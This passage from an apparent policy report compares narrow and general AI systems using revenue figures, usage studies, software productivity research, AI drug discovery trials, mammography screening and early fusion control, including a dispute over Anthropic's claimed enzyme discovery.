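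How far that four-fifths supports the case for narrow tools depends on what McKinsey counted. The same report gives a wider estimate for generative AI of $6.1 trillion to $7.9 trillion, which includes the time workers would save across all their activities. On that estimate, the share from other AI and analytics drops to about two-thirds. McKinsey's categories also don't match the distinction between narrow and general systems. A model that only designs proteins, for instance, is both generative and narrow. The estimate dates from a time when the best-known general systems were assistants, so it is weak evidence about agents that work alone for hours. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI and has an interest in large totals, although that doesn't obviously favour one kind of AI over the other.

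Its later surveys ask firms about the results they have seen. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August 2026, 37% of firms reported any effect of AI on their earnings before interest and tax, about the same share as a year before. Over the same year, the share of large firms rolling out agents widely rose from 27% to 40%.

The flat figure is compatible with the rapid growth in sales of general models. If a law firm pays Anthropic $1 million and saves $1 million in staff time, Anthropic's revenue rises and the law firm's profit stays the same. Firms may also be in the early, disappointing part of the J-curve, or the agents may not be very useful to them yet. The 37% covers AI as a whole, so it can't help to decide between narrow and general systems. It also counts a firm that gained a little the same as one that gained a lot.

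### Why revenue can't settle the question

Revenue measures what a seller earns from a product, which can be far from what the product is worth to society. If two shoe shops pay Meta to win customers from each other, Meta earns more, but people may buy the same number of shoes. Revenue can also understate a tool's value. DeepMind gives away AlphaFold's predicted protein structures, so one of the most admired narrow tools in science barely appears in a comparison of revenue. Such a comparison also omits the benefit to the many people who use general assistants without paying.

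Competition can even lower revenue while benefiting customers. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Customers got the same work done for less, but their savings appear as a loss in sales figures.

Sales of general models also include many for narrow uses. Prothom Alo attributes Anthropic's growth particularly to Claude Code, an agent that writes software, and Financial Express describes a similar surge in demand for OpenAI's equivalent, Codex. A firm that uses a general model only for programming might have been served just as well by a model that could do nothing else. But such a model might also be much less useful, because a programmer needs to understand what the software is for, which could be anything from payroll to plant breeding. We can't tell from sales figures which is true,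 because firms have had few purely narrow coding tools of similar quality to choose instead.

Most of Anthropic's growth comes from customers who pay by the amount of text the model processes. Anews reports that revenue from these customers rose by $24.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, while subscription revenue rose by $6.5 billion. The bill is calculated the same way whether the model sorts invoices all day or does a different job every hour, so these figures don't separate specialised from general use. The five largest customers brought in about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in those nine months, so a change in what a few companies need could change these figures.

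Advertising also makes it harder to separate what general and specialised systems earn. Freedom Bunker puts ChatGPT's advertising business at $3 billion a year, or about 6% of OpenAI's run rate. People come to ChatGPT for a general assistant, but advertisers pay to reach them, and Meta's narrow system does the same job of matching advertisers with users.

Published figures don't separate revenue from assistants and revenue from agents, which would be the most useful split for judging a narrow-only policy. A rule against general agents would threaten products like Claude Code and Codex when they work through long tasks by themselves, and reports from investors and customers of Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that such products drove much of the revenue growth in 2026. But programmers can also use these products as assistants and approve each change, so some unknown share of that revenue would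 survive the rule.

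## Which everyday services need a general system?

Sales figures can't show which customers really needed a general model, but the requests that people make reveal more. A service probably needs a general system if at least one of these is true:

- Its designers can't list in advance the kinds of request it will receive.
- It has to combine knowledge from several domains.
- Its users can't say which tool they need.

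The list only has to cover *kinds* of request. Nobody could write down every journey that drivers will ask about, but every request to a navigation app consists of a start, a destination and perhaps a departure time. Under this test, a job can also be narrow even when a company uses a general model for it. For example, a firm may buy a general model to sort its post because that costs less than building a sorter.

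### Six services

| Service | Can designers list the kinds of request? | Does it combine domains? | Do users know which tool they need? | Does it need a general system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Translation | Yes | Often | Yes | It needs broad knowledge but has one use |
| Customer support | Mostly | Sometimes | Yes | Only for unusual requests |
| Tutoring | Within one course | Often | Not always | Not for a fixed course |
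| Programming | No | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Personal assistant | No | Yes | No | Yes |

These answers are judgements, and translation is the hardest service to classify. In 1960 the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel gave the example "The box was in the pen." To translate it into a language with different words for a writing pen and a playpen, a translator has to know that boxes don't fit inside writing pens. A sentence could depend on a fact about anything, so a good translation system has to learn from text on every subject, even if it only translates. A rule limiting what systems are trained on might therefore forbid it, even though a rule limiting what they are used for would permit it.

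A customer support tool is easier to keep narrow, because a company's past conversations already contain most of what its customers will ask. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 support workers at a company that sells business software. The company gave them access at different times to a tool that combined an OpenAI GPT model with training on the company's own support chats. The tool suggested replies, which workers could send, edit or ignore. Workers with the tool solved 15% more problems per hour on average. The least experienced workers gained most, while the most experienced became only slightly faster but the quality of their work fell a little.

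The tool was a general model used for one narrow job, customer support. The study compared workers who had the tool with workers who didn't, so it doesn't show whether a model trained only for that job would have helped as much.

A tutor for a fixed algebra course can be narrow too. But a pupil who can't solve a physics problem may be stuck on the physics, the algebra or the wording of the question, and often doesn't know which. That pupil needs a tutor with several kinds of knowledge, though not necessarily a very powerful one. The March edition of the Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026), a series of reports on how people use Claude, found that users chose Opus, Anthropic's most capable class of model, for 34% of software developers' tasks but only 12% of tutors' tasks. The difference may instead be because students are more careful about using up their allowance.

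A personal assistant meets all three conditions. Someone might ask it to find a dentist who takes their insurance and has an appointment available when their daughter isn't at football practice. Narrow tools could search the insurer's list and read the calendar, but something would still have to understand the request and choose the tools. For years Siri and Alexa did both by recognising a limited set of commands, and people mostly used them for things like timers and music.

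### What people ask for

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), the largest public study of ChatGPT's users, used software to sort a sample of conversations by topic. Three topics accounted for nearly 80% of them: practical guidance, seeking information and writing. This is weaker support for a few narrow tools than it may appear, because "practical guidance" covers many different jobs. It includes how-to advice on almost anything, as well as tutoring and teaching, which made up 10.2% of all messages according to the blog post *How people use ChatGPT, for work and not* (2025).

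OpenAI now publishes similar figures every month. In September 2026, practical guidance made up 28.1% of ChatGPT messages, writing 21.4% and seeking information 20.2% (Search Engine Journal, *ChatGPT Data*, 2026). Coding help had fallen to 4.6% (Rijo, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, 2026). The data exclude companies' Enterprise accounts and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, so they miss a lot of work-related use.

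The most common tasks make up a much smaller share of use when the categories are finer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) divides work requests into 165 activities. Across 74 countries, the ten most common activities made up an average of 51.1% of work messages in the third quarter of 2026, down from 56.0% in early 2025. Anthropic sorts conversations into a much longer list of occupational tasks, and the top ten made up 19% of conversations on its Claude.ai website in February 2026, down from 24% three months earlier. Ten excellent narrow tools, one for each of those tasks, would have served fewer than a fifth of the conversations.

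That is a flatter spread than in the earlier example of 10,000 tasks whose value falls with rank, where the top ten hold about 30% of the total. Counting conversations doesn't measure value, but use also seems to broaden with experience. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Users Are Now Mostly Non-English* (2026) reports that after six months people try twice as many different tasks. If users don't know at the start what they will want, a designer could hardly list it for them.

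Businesses that connect their own software directly to Claude use it for more repetitive work. Their top ten tasks made up 33% of this traffic, up from 28% in August 2025, and customer support, such as help with bills, is common. These tasks are better candidates for narrow tools.

The figures are less precise than their decimal places suggest. Chatterji and colleagues put information-seeking at 24% of use in mid-2025, while OpenAI's newer series puts it at 18.3% for June 2025, even though both used the same instructions for the sorting software. All of this data is also biased against narrow tools, because people who want directions, for example, mostly open a map, so their requests never reach ChatGPT.

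### Code written and software released

General systems have had their most obvious effect on everyday work in programming, where researchers can measure it because programmers' tools record nearly everything they do. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools.

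The study covered three generations of coding tools. Autocomplete suggests code as a developer types, interactive agents write and edit code alongside the developer, and autonomous agents work on a task alone. Together, the tools multiplied output by very different amounts at different stages of the work.

| Stage | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code written | 17.3 times |
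| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Software releases | 1.3 times |

The authors' explanation is that people still have to review, test and release the code, and extra code is a poor substitute for their effort. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25, where zero would mean that code can't replace human effort at all. If code and human effort matter equally at some stage, and both start at 1, this implies:

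output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%. The equal weights are this report's illustrative assumption, but output has a ceiling whatever the weights are, as long as people still do some of the work.

Users seem to have gained even less than the release figures suggest. The number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, including Apple's and Google's, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. The apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The marketplaces don't include software that companies write for themselves, which is a large omission. Eastwood also points out in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers estimated no effect of autonomous agents on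 releases, because those agents can't release software directly.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the same bottleneck at one company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the pull requests they completed. By April 2026 the monthly average per active developer had risen from 21.2 to 44.3, a 2.09-fold increase. Some of that increase might have happened anyway, so the researchers also compared developers with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same month, which gave a preferred estimate of a 1.46-fold increase. Two stricter methods gave smaller effects that were at best weakly distinguishable from zero, though the researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

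The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The company didn't have to undo a larger share of its changes, which is reassuring, but nobody measured what the extra code was worth. The company was also an unusually favourable place for AI, with no limit on how much developers could use it.

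Other estimates are much lower. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), published in *Science*, found that AI wrote about 29% of new Python functions (short blocks of code) in the United States, and that this raised developers' quarterly code output by 3.6%.

Programming easily passes the test for generality, but the benefit so far is much smaller than the amount of code suggests. Supporters of a narrow-only policy could therefore argue that such a policy would lose little, while supporters of general agents could reply that people are the bottleneck and that agents able to review and release software would remove it. The data are compatible with both arguments, because no one has yet observed developers who hand over the whole process.

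### Does each step need a general model?

Even a service that needs a general system may not need one for every step. To process an invoice, for example, an agent might call a language model once to find the date, again to choose an account and again to write a database entry in a fixed format. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from researchers at the chip company Nvidia, argues that each call like these uses a tiny part of what a large model can do. It says a small model, defined as one that runs on an ordinary consumer device, could do most of these jobs after some extra training. By the paper's figures, a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns) costs 10 to 30 times less to run than one with 70 to 175 billion.

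They also describe how to make the switch. Developers record the calls that an agent makes to its large model, group similar calls together, and train a small model on each group, often with 10,000 to 100,000 examples. Using the general system first gives developers a list of requests that nobody could have written in advance.

The usual objection is that broad understanding helps even with narrow jobs. A large model with general business knowledge may interpret "net 30" on an invoice as a payment term, while a small one might treat it as a quantity. Larger models of the same generation do tend to perform better across many specialised language tasks. The Nvidia paper replies that these comparisons usually leave out the extra training a small model would get for its particular job, and that agents break complicated problems into steps so simple that broad understanding hardly matters.

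I think the reply works for repetitive steps, but it depends on the problem already having been broken down correctly, which is often the hard part. The proposal also keeps a large model for tasks that need general reasoning or open conversation. Most of its small models are themselves general models, trained on text about many subjects before being specialised. The argument is therefore good evidence that services could use general models less often and more cheaply, but much weaker evidence that they could do without them.

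### Assistant or agent

A service that needs a general system may not need an autonomous one. A general assistant is enough when a person can use each answer before asking for the next, as in tutoring, translation and most advice. A general agent is necessary when the job involves many steps across different kinds of software and the person doesn't want to supervise them. For example, an assistant can find three possible dentists, but it takes an agent to book one, move a meeting and file the insurance claim.

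Most recorded use of ChatGPT needed only an assistant. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that in the 2025 study, 49% of messages asked for information or advice, 40% asked ChatGPT to produce something (usually text), and 11% expressed a view or feeling. But ChatGPT was mainly an assistant at the time, so people had little reason to ask it for anything else.

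Anthropic sells both ways of working, so it can compare them more directly. In the June edition of its index, Anthropic (2026) rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much Claude decided for itself. Claude Code, its programming agent, scored 0.37 points higher on average than ordinary chat and Cowork, another Anthropic product. About two-thirds of the gap came from people delegating more to Claude Code on the same tasks. A typical blog post took 13 rounds of discussion in chat or Cowork but a single instruction in Claude Code. Without the agent, such tasks would take people more time and effort, but they could still get them done.

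In the study by Demirer and colleagues, adding autonomous agents to the earlier tools raised commits from 2.4 to 2.8 times the starting level, an increase of about 17%. This roughly indicates how much programmers would have lost at that stage of the work if only autonomous agents had been banned. The loss would be larger if interactive agents were banned too, since developers can also leave some of those to work through long tasks. Supervision remains common. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents at Anthropic spend around 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond.

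### What consumers would pay to keep

Many people use general assistants for free, so economists can't use the price to estimate the benefit. One method is to offer people money to give up a service. If someone would stop using it for a month for $100 but not for $50, it is worth between $50 and $100 a month to them. Collis and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy*, used this method for generative AI and got an average of $98 a month. Over a year, and across roughly 82 million American users, that comes to about $97 billion for 2024.

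These are survey answers, and people often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. But the method suits this question well, because anyone who gave up generative AI would still have had search engines, maps and other older tools. The $98 is therefore close to what general assistants *added* to the narrow tools of the time. It probably overstates the lasting loss from a ban on general assistants, since companies would then build better narrow tools, but the assistants have also improved a great deal since 2024.

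Narrow tools can be worth even more to their users than generative AI. *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers, 2019) found that the median American would want $3,648 to go without digital maps for a year, about three times the yearly value of generative AI in the later survey. The surveys are years apart and not strictly comparable, but the difference is large. Hardly any of the $97 billion came from general agents, which barely existed in 2024, so a rule that banned only agents would have preserved nearly all of that value.

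## Which medical gains can specialised models reach?

Both sides of the debate put medicine near the top of AI's promised benefits, and Aguirre concedes that some cures will take longer to arrive without AGI. The length of the delay depends on whether specialised models can speed up the slow parts of drug development. So far these models have helped most in the laboratory, but testing drugs on people takes the longest and costs the most.

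### Finding a target and designing a molecule

A drug project usually starts with a target, which is a molecule in the body (often a protein) that a drug could block or activate to treat a disease. Chemists then look for a compound that acts on the target and does little harm elsewhere. They test it on cells and animals before anyone gives it to a person.

Specialised models can suggest drug targets by searching biological data and published research for links between proteins and diseases. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* describes how Insilico Medicine, a company that discovers drugs with AI, used such models to pick out an enzyme called TNIK as a target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a deadly disease that scars the lungs. Other models then generated molecules shaped to bond with one part of the enzyme and fill a deep pocket beside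 it. The company settled on one, now called rentosertib, about 18 months after it began looking for a target. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* puts the usual time at three to five years. Insilico also reports spending about $150,000 to get that far, but *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* advises caution because the time and cost are the industry's own figures.

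Large drugmakers report similar savings in CNA's *Big Pharma, with eye on Anthropic*. Novo Nordisk has gone from about eight rounds of designing, making and testing new molecules, at eight weeks each, to about three rounds of four weeks, which cuts the total from about 64 weeks to 12. Novartis projects used to take an average of three years to produce a drug candidate and now take between 18 months and two years. Specialised models probably account for much of the time saved, since many drug programmes use AlphaFold to predict the shape of the target and other models to design a molecule that fits it. But Novo Nordisk also uses Anthropic's general models and doesn't say how much time each piece of software saved.

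Models can also flag molecules that are likely to be toxic, so chemists waste fewer animal tests on them. But the animal tests still take months and poorly predict what happens in people. Before TNIK, researchers had proposed several other targets for pulmonary fibrosis that led to no effective treatment.

Two well-known antibiotics found with AI have published results in mice. In 2020 a team at MIT that included Jonathan Stokes and James Collins trained a neural network on about 2,300 compounds, each labelled with whether it stopped the bacterium *E. coli* from growing. From a library of about 6,000 existing drugs and experimental compounds, the network picked out halicin, which other researchers had studied as a diabetes treatment. Halicin cleared infections with resistant bacteria in mice. In 2023 Stokes, Collins and others used a similar method to find abaucin, which acts mainly against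 a single dangerous hospital bacterium and controlled wound infections in mice. Neither study tested its antibiotic on people. Companies have little reason to pay for human trials, because doctors keep new antibiotics in reserve and so few are sold.

### Three phases of human trials

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in America, describes three phases of trials. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* summarises them.

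| Phase | People | What it tests | Length | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Safety and dose | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Whether the drug seems to work | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | Whether it works better than the alternative, and is safe | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% |

Multiplying the last column gives a 6% to 7% chance of passing all three. Other estimates are higher. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* says regulators approve about 12% of candidates, a rate that has barely changed in decades.

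Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, examined the record of biotechnology companies built around AI. By December 2023 the companies' molecules had completed 24 phase 1 trials, according to *Clinical potential of AI in drug discovery and development*, and 21 (88%) had succeeded. The historical average is 40% to 65%, according to Health Tech World's *AI-discovered drugs achieved higher success rate than those by humans* (2024).

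The advantage may be smaller than it looks. With only 24 molecules, the true success rate could be between about 69% and 96%, and the bottom of that range is no better than the 70% that the FDA gives for all drugs. In addition, some of the molecules were existing drugs that AI had matched with a new disease. Such drugs have often passed a safety trial already, so they should be likely to pass phase 1.

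Phase 2 is a harder test, because a safe, well-made molecule still fails if its target has little to do with the disease. Jayatunga and colleagues found a phase 2 success rate of about 40%, from even fewer trials. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports a more recent rate of 45% for companies built around AI, compared with 29% for the whole industry, again on limited data. If that gap lasts, it will matter more than the phase 1 result, but a handful of failures could erase it.

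AI can occasionally remove part of a human trial. Sanofi told CNA that it saved at least a year on lunsekimig, an asthma drug, by using AI to interpret early biological results, which let it skip a study to choose the dose. General assistants help with the paperwork. *Anthropic unveils Claude for Life Sciences* (Buntz, 2025) reports Anthropic's claim that Novo Nordisk used Claude to cut the time spent on clinical study documents from more than ten weeks to ten minutes. Ten weeks is a small part of a trial that lasts for years, and the ten-minute figure presumably leaves out the time people spend checking the result.

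### The drugs that have gone furthest

By October 2026 the FDA had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed with AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The two most informative candidates are rentosertib, which had a new target, and zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill with an already known target.

After testing rentosertib's safety in healthy volunteers, Insilico moved to a phase 2a trial in China. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* reports that researchers randomly assigned 71 patients to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, and side effects such as liver problems, diarrhoea and low potassium were rare. The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that it rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres on the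 highest dose and fell by 20.3 on the placebo. The smallest change that matters to patients is roughly 80 millilitres.

This is an encouraging result for a disease that normally only gets worse. But each group had about 18 people, so a few unusual patients could have shifted the averages. Twelve weeks is also a short time to judge a drug that people may need for years. A phase 3 trial that began in September 2026 should be much more informative. It will treat about 320 patients for a year at 47 centres in China, with the main results due around October 2029.

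The evidence for zasocitinib is far stronger. Takeda (2026), the drug's Japanese owner, reported two phase 3 trials comparing it with a placebo and with apremilast, an older pill. After 16 weeks, about 70% of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin in both trials, compared with 11% to 13% on the placebo and 30% to 32% on apremilast. Serious medical problems were also more common on zasocitinib, affecting 3.0% of patients, compared with 1.5% on apremilast and fewer than 1% on the placebo, though Takeda says it found no new safety concerns. BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* reports that zasocitinib also beat Sotyktu, an approved drug with the same target, in a separate trial. Takeda expects the FDA's decision in the first quarter of 2027.

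Calling zasocitinib an AI drug overstates AI's role. Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered it, assessed more than 13,000 compounds using both machine learning and physics-based simulations, and its head of research rejects the label "first AI-approved drug". The label hardly matters for a narrow-only policy, since a physics simulation is as specialised as any AI tool and would remain legal.

Nimbus designed zasocitinib to block TYK2, an enzyme involved in inflammation that other companies were already targeting. One of their drugs, Sotyktu, reached the market in 2022. Zasocitinib is more selective, so patients can take it at a higher effective dose. Dermatology Times' *AI-Driven Chemistry* reports modelling which estimates that, at the doses patients take, zasocitinib blocks about 91% of TYK2's activity over a day, compared with 24% for Sotyktu. The strongest human results for computer-aided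 design therefore come from a better drug for a known target. The evidence that specialised models can find good new targets comes mostly from small trials like rentosertib's.

### Reading mammograms

Specialised AI can also improve care without any new drug. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan. In the other group, software estimated the risk, sent each scan to one or two radiologists accordingly, and helped them spot possible cancers.

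Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, counted the cancers found between screenings, after a scan had seemed clear. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, or about 82 and 93 women (HealthDay, *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate*, 2026). The researchers designed the trial to show that AI-supported screening was no worse, and it did. The difference of 11 women could easily be chance, so the trial does not establish the 12% reduction reported in headlines.

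Other results give better reasons to use the software. Standard reading caught 73.8% of the cancers, and AI-supported reading caught significantly more, according to epocrates, a reference service for doctors. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer, so the extra detection did not bring more false alarms. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI support cut radiologists' reading work by 44% and found 29% more cancers at screening (ICT&health, *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers*, 2026).

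Some of the extra cancers might never have harmed anyone, and the trial has not yet shown that fewer women die. Saving nearly half of the radiologists' reading time with no loss of accuracy is still a benefit. A general system would probably add little to it, because every request is of the same kind and the radiologist knows which tool to use.

### Why faster discovery isn't enough

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a computation can only save the time that this part takes. If that part takes a fraction *p* of the original time and becomes *s* times faster, then:

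overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

The same arithmetic, now known as Amdahl's law, applies to developing a drug. According to CNA, a drug usually takes 10 to 15 years to go from start to market. If a drug takes 12 years and four of those come before human trials, *p* is one third.

| What AI speeds up | Years before trials | Years of trials and approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 8 | 12 |
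| Early work, twice as fast | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Early work, made instant | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Early work, made instant, and trials, twice as fast | 0 | 4 | 4 |

If the early work took no time at all, the whole process would be a third shorter, which is the most that better molecule design could save. Halving it, which is about the most that drugmakers now claim to do, would shorten the process by a sixth. Waqas Haque, a cancer doctor at the University of Chicago who helped count the 129 AI-enabled drugs in human trials in March 2026, doubts that regulators will approve such drugs any sooner than others.

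Raising the success rate could do much more than speeding up early work. Suppose that companies put 100 new drugs a year into trials and that 12 of them eventually reach patients. If AI made the early work instant, the four years' worth of drugs already in laboratories would enter trials at once. This would lead to 48 extra approvals, but then the flow would return to 12 a year. If AI instead doubled the success rate, there would be 12 extra approvals every year. The two gains would be equal after four years, and the gain from the higher success rate would keep growing after that.

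Faster laboratories could also start more projects, but someone would have to pay for the extra trials. KSL reports that the industry already spends about $140 billion a year on testing drugs in people. Testing ten times as many candidates of the same quality would cost roughly ten times as much. With better candidates, companies would get more medicines from the trials they already run.

Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* faults Amodei for confusing a trial's chance of success with its speed. It also points out that AI needs detailed data from people, especially from small early trials, before it can design drugs that are more likely to work in people. A company that wants better predictions may therefore have to run more trials first.

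Some firms use simulated patients to try to predict trial failures. BioinvestGPT, a Danish start-up, gave Reuters its forecasts for several well-known trials before the results came out, and five of the first six were right. This is a fairer test than explaining results afterwards, but coin tosses would get at least five of six right about 11% of the time. The company's one mistake was to predict success for a heart drug that failed in a late-stage trial, which is an expensive kind of error.

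McKinsey reports that spending on AI drug discovery goes mainly to tasks the technology already does well, such as designing molecules, and less to proving that drugs work. Isomorphic Labs, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, has raised at least $7.7 billion without starting a human trial, according to BioSpace's *Summit’s rejection, Isomorphic’s record $5B raise, obesity and Alzheimer’s in the spotlight*.

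### Amodei's virtual biologist

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicts that powerful AI could achieve in 5 to 10 years what would otherwise take human biologists 50 to 100. His list of possible results includes preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious disease, cutting cancer deaths by 95% or more, and doubling the human lifespan. He says he didn't use a rigorous method to produce the list.

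Amodei argues more carefully for the speed. He thinks that perhaps one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are ways to measure or change living things, such as gene sequencing, better microscopes and CRISPR gene editing. He believes they depend mainly on talent, because the same few people often make several of them and many could have come much sooner. Biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. If a shortage of talent limits such discoveries, millions of brilliant artificial researchers might make them ten times as often.

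A better AlphaFold would not satisfy Amodei. He calls AlphaFold a proof of principle, "albeit with a narrow tool in a narrow domain", and says he isn't talking about software that only analyses data. He assigns general AI the work that a senior scientist does now: choosing and designing experiments, directing people or robots to carry them out, inventing new methods, and connecting facts from distant parts of biology. A general assistant could help with all of this while scientists made the decisions, but Amodei's forecast relies on systems that do the work by themselves, which even Aguirre's Tool AI would exclude.

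Much of the disagreement with Aguirre is about who will invent scientific instruments. Aguirre wants scientists to have better ones, and most of the discoveries Amodei lists are instruments. Amodei argues that talent is the bottleneck because the same people make several discoveries. But they may do so because success brings them money, equipment and good students, in which case more talent alone would help less.

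Amodei argues that Amdahl's law limits how soon any single drug can arrive, but not how many drugs can be in development at once. He accepts that experiments cause some unavoidable delay, so he doubts that AI could deliver a century of progress in one year. But he thinks the delay could shrink to about a year per drug, because very effective drugs are much easier to test. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many patients. mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 won approval in nine months.

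Covid was an unusually favourable case, though. The virus was spreading so fast that researchers could see within months whether vaccinated people caught it less often, and scientists had already worked on mRNA for decades. A trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease has to wait until enough people on the placebo become ill, however capable the drug's designer. Amodei hopes for better biological signs of ageing, because without them a trial of a drug that slows ageing could take decades. He also hopes that simulations will one day replace some human testing, but regulators would first need evidence from human trials that the simulations were reliable.

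Some drugmakers think he is promising too much. Aliza Apple, who runs an AI programme at Eli Lilly, told CNA that before talking about curing every disease, "it would be great for them to cure one".

### The disputed enzyme discovery

In September 2026 Anthropic announced what looked like an early example of the virtual biologist. Its researchers gave Claude five examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and told it to search enormous gene databases for interesting new ones. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. They identified more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes and chose 20 for closer study, a job that Anthropic says would take an expert weeks or months. One agent found a row of short, repeating pieces of DNA beside an enzyme gene in viruses that infect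 bacteria. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, and Amodei suggested it might be a new way to edit genes.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. They had not published their work but had shared drafts and findings with Claude while using it to write code and edit manuscripts (The Irish Times, *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). Mestre suspects that Anthropic used this material to train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, that its biologists couldn't see them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system.

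The company accepts that other researchers had already identified the enzyme, according to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*. It claims to have discovered only the enzyme's link with the repeating DNA, which Mestre says his team found more than a year earlier. Nobody has shown that his data reached the model, and he admits that the overlap could be a coincidence. Outsiders can't settle the matter without a closer look at what the agents did, and Anthropic's report did not include the agents' exact instructions.

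If Anthropic's account is right, the agents did several things that Amodei says only general systems can do. They wrote their own search software, decided which leads to follow, and found data from a 2022 experiment that supported their idea. A specialised program could have searched for repeating DNA beside these genes, but only after someone had thought of looking for it. If the agents drew on Mestre's work, that idea came from Mestre.

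Even on Anthropic's account, the discovery is weak evidence for a tenfold acceleration. Human scientists did all the laboratory experiments, and no one yet knows what the system does. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota calls the results very interesting but says they don't demonstrate gene editing. Mestre first came across the enzymes in 2022 and was still working on them in 2026. If the search would have taken two months of a four-year project, making it instant would save about 4% of the time. The agents could also search for hundreds of other systems at once, but laboratories would then need many more people or robots to find out which were useful.

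### Getting treatment to patients

New drugs also have to reach the people who need them. Amodei argues that they do this more successfully than most technologies, because doctors and patients generally use new drugs once they exist. He adds that whether infectious diseases disappear everywhere or only in some places depends on poverty and inequality.

Tuberculosis shows how large that gap can be. Doctors have been able to cure most cases for more than half a century, yet the disease still kills over a million people a year, according to the World Health Organization. Better drugs would help, especially against resistant strains, and specialised software can already find likely cases on chest X-rays. But a clinic also needs an X-ray machine, a test to confirm the diagnosis, and enough staff and medicine to treat each patient for several months.

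## What can specialised AI contribute to energy, materials and the climate?

Specialised AI can already control experimental fusion machines, predict which crystals are stable, and slightly reduce the energy that factories and buildings use. So far this has done little to cut emissions or the price of electricity. As with drugs, most of the slow stages come after the software has been used, but in energy they involve permits and money as well as science.

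### How a neural network holds a plasma

Fusion releases energy by forcing light atomic nuclei together. The most studied machine for doing this is the tokamak, a ring-shaped vessel in which magnets confine a plasma (an electrically charged gas) at more than 100 million degrees Celsius. A vertically stretched plasma keeps its heat better but is unstable, because any small movement up or down grows exponentially:

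displacement after *t* seconds = starting displacement × e^(γ*t*)

If the growth rate γ is 1,400 per second, a displacement of one millimetre grows to one centimetre in 1.6 milliseconds. The control system therefore has to keep measuring the plasma and pushing it back.

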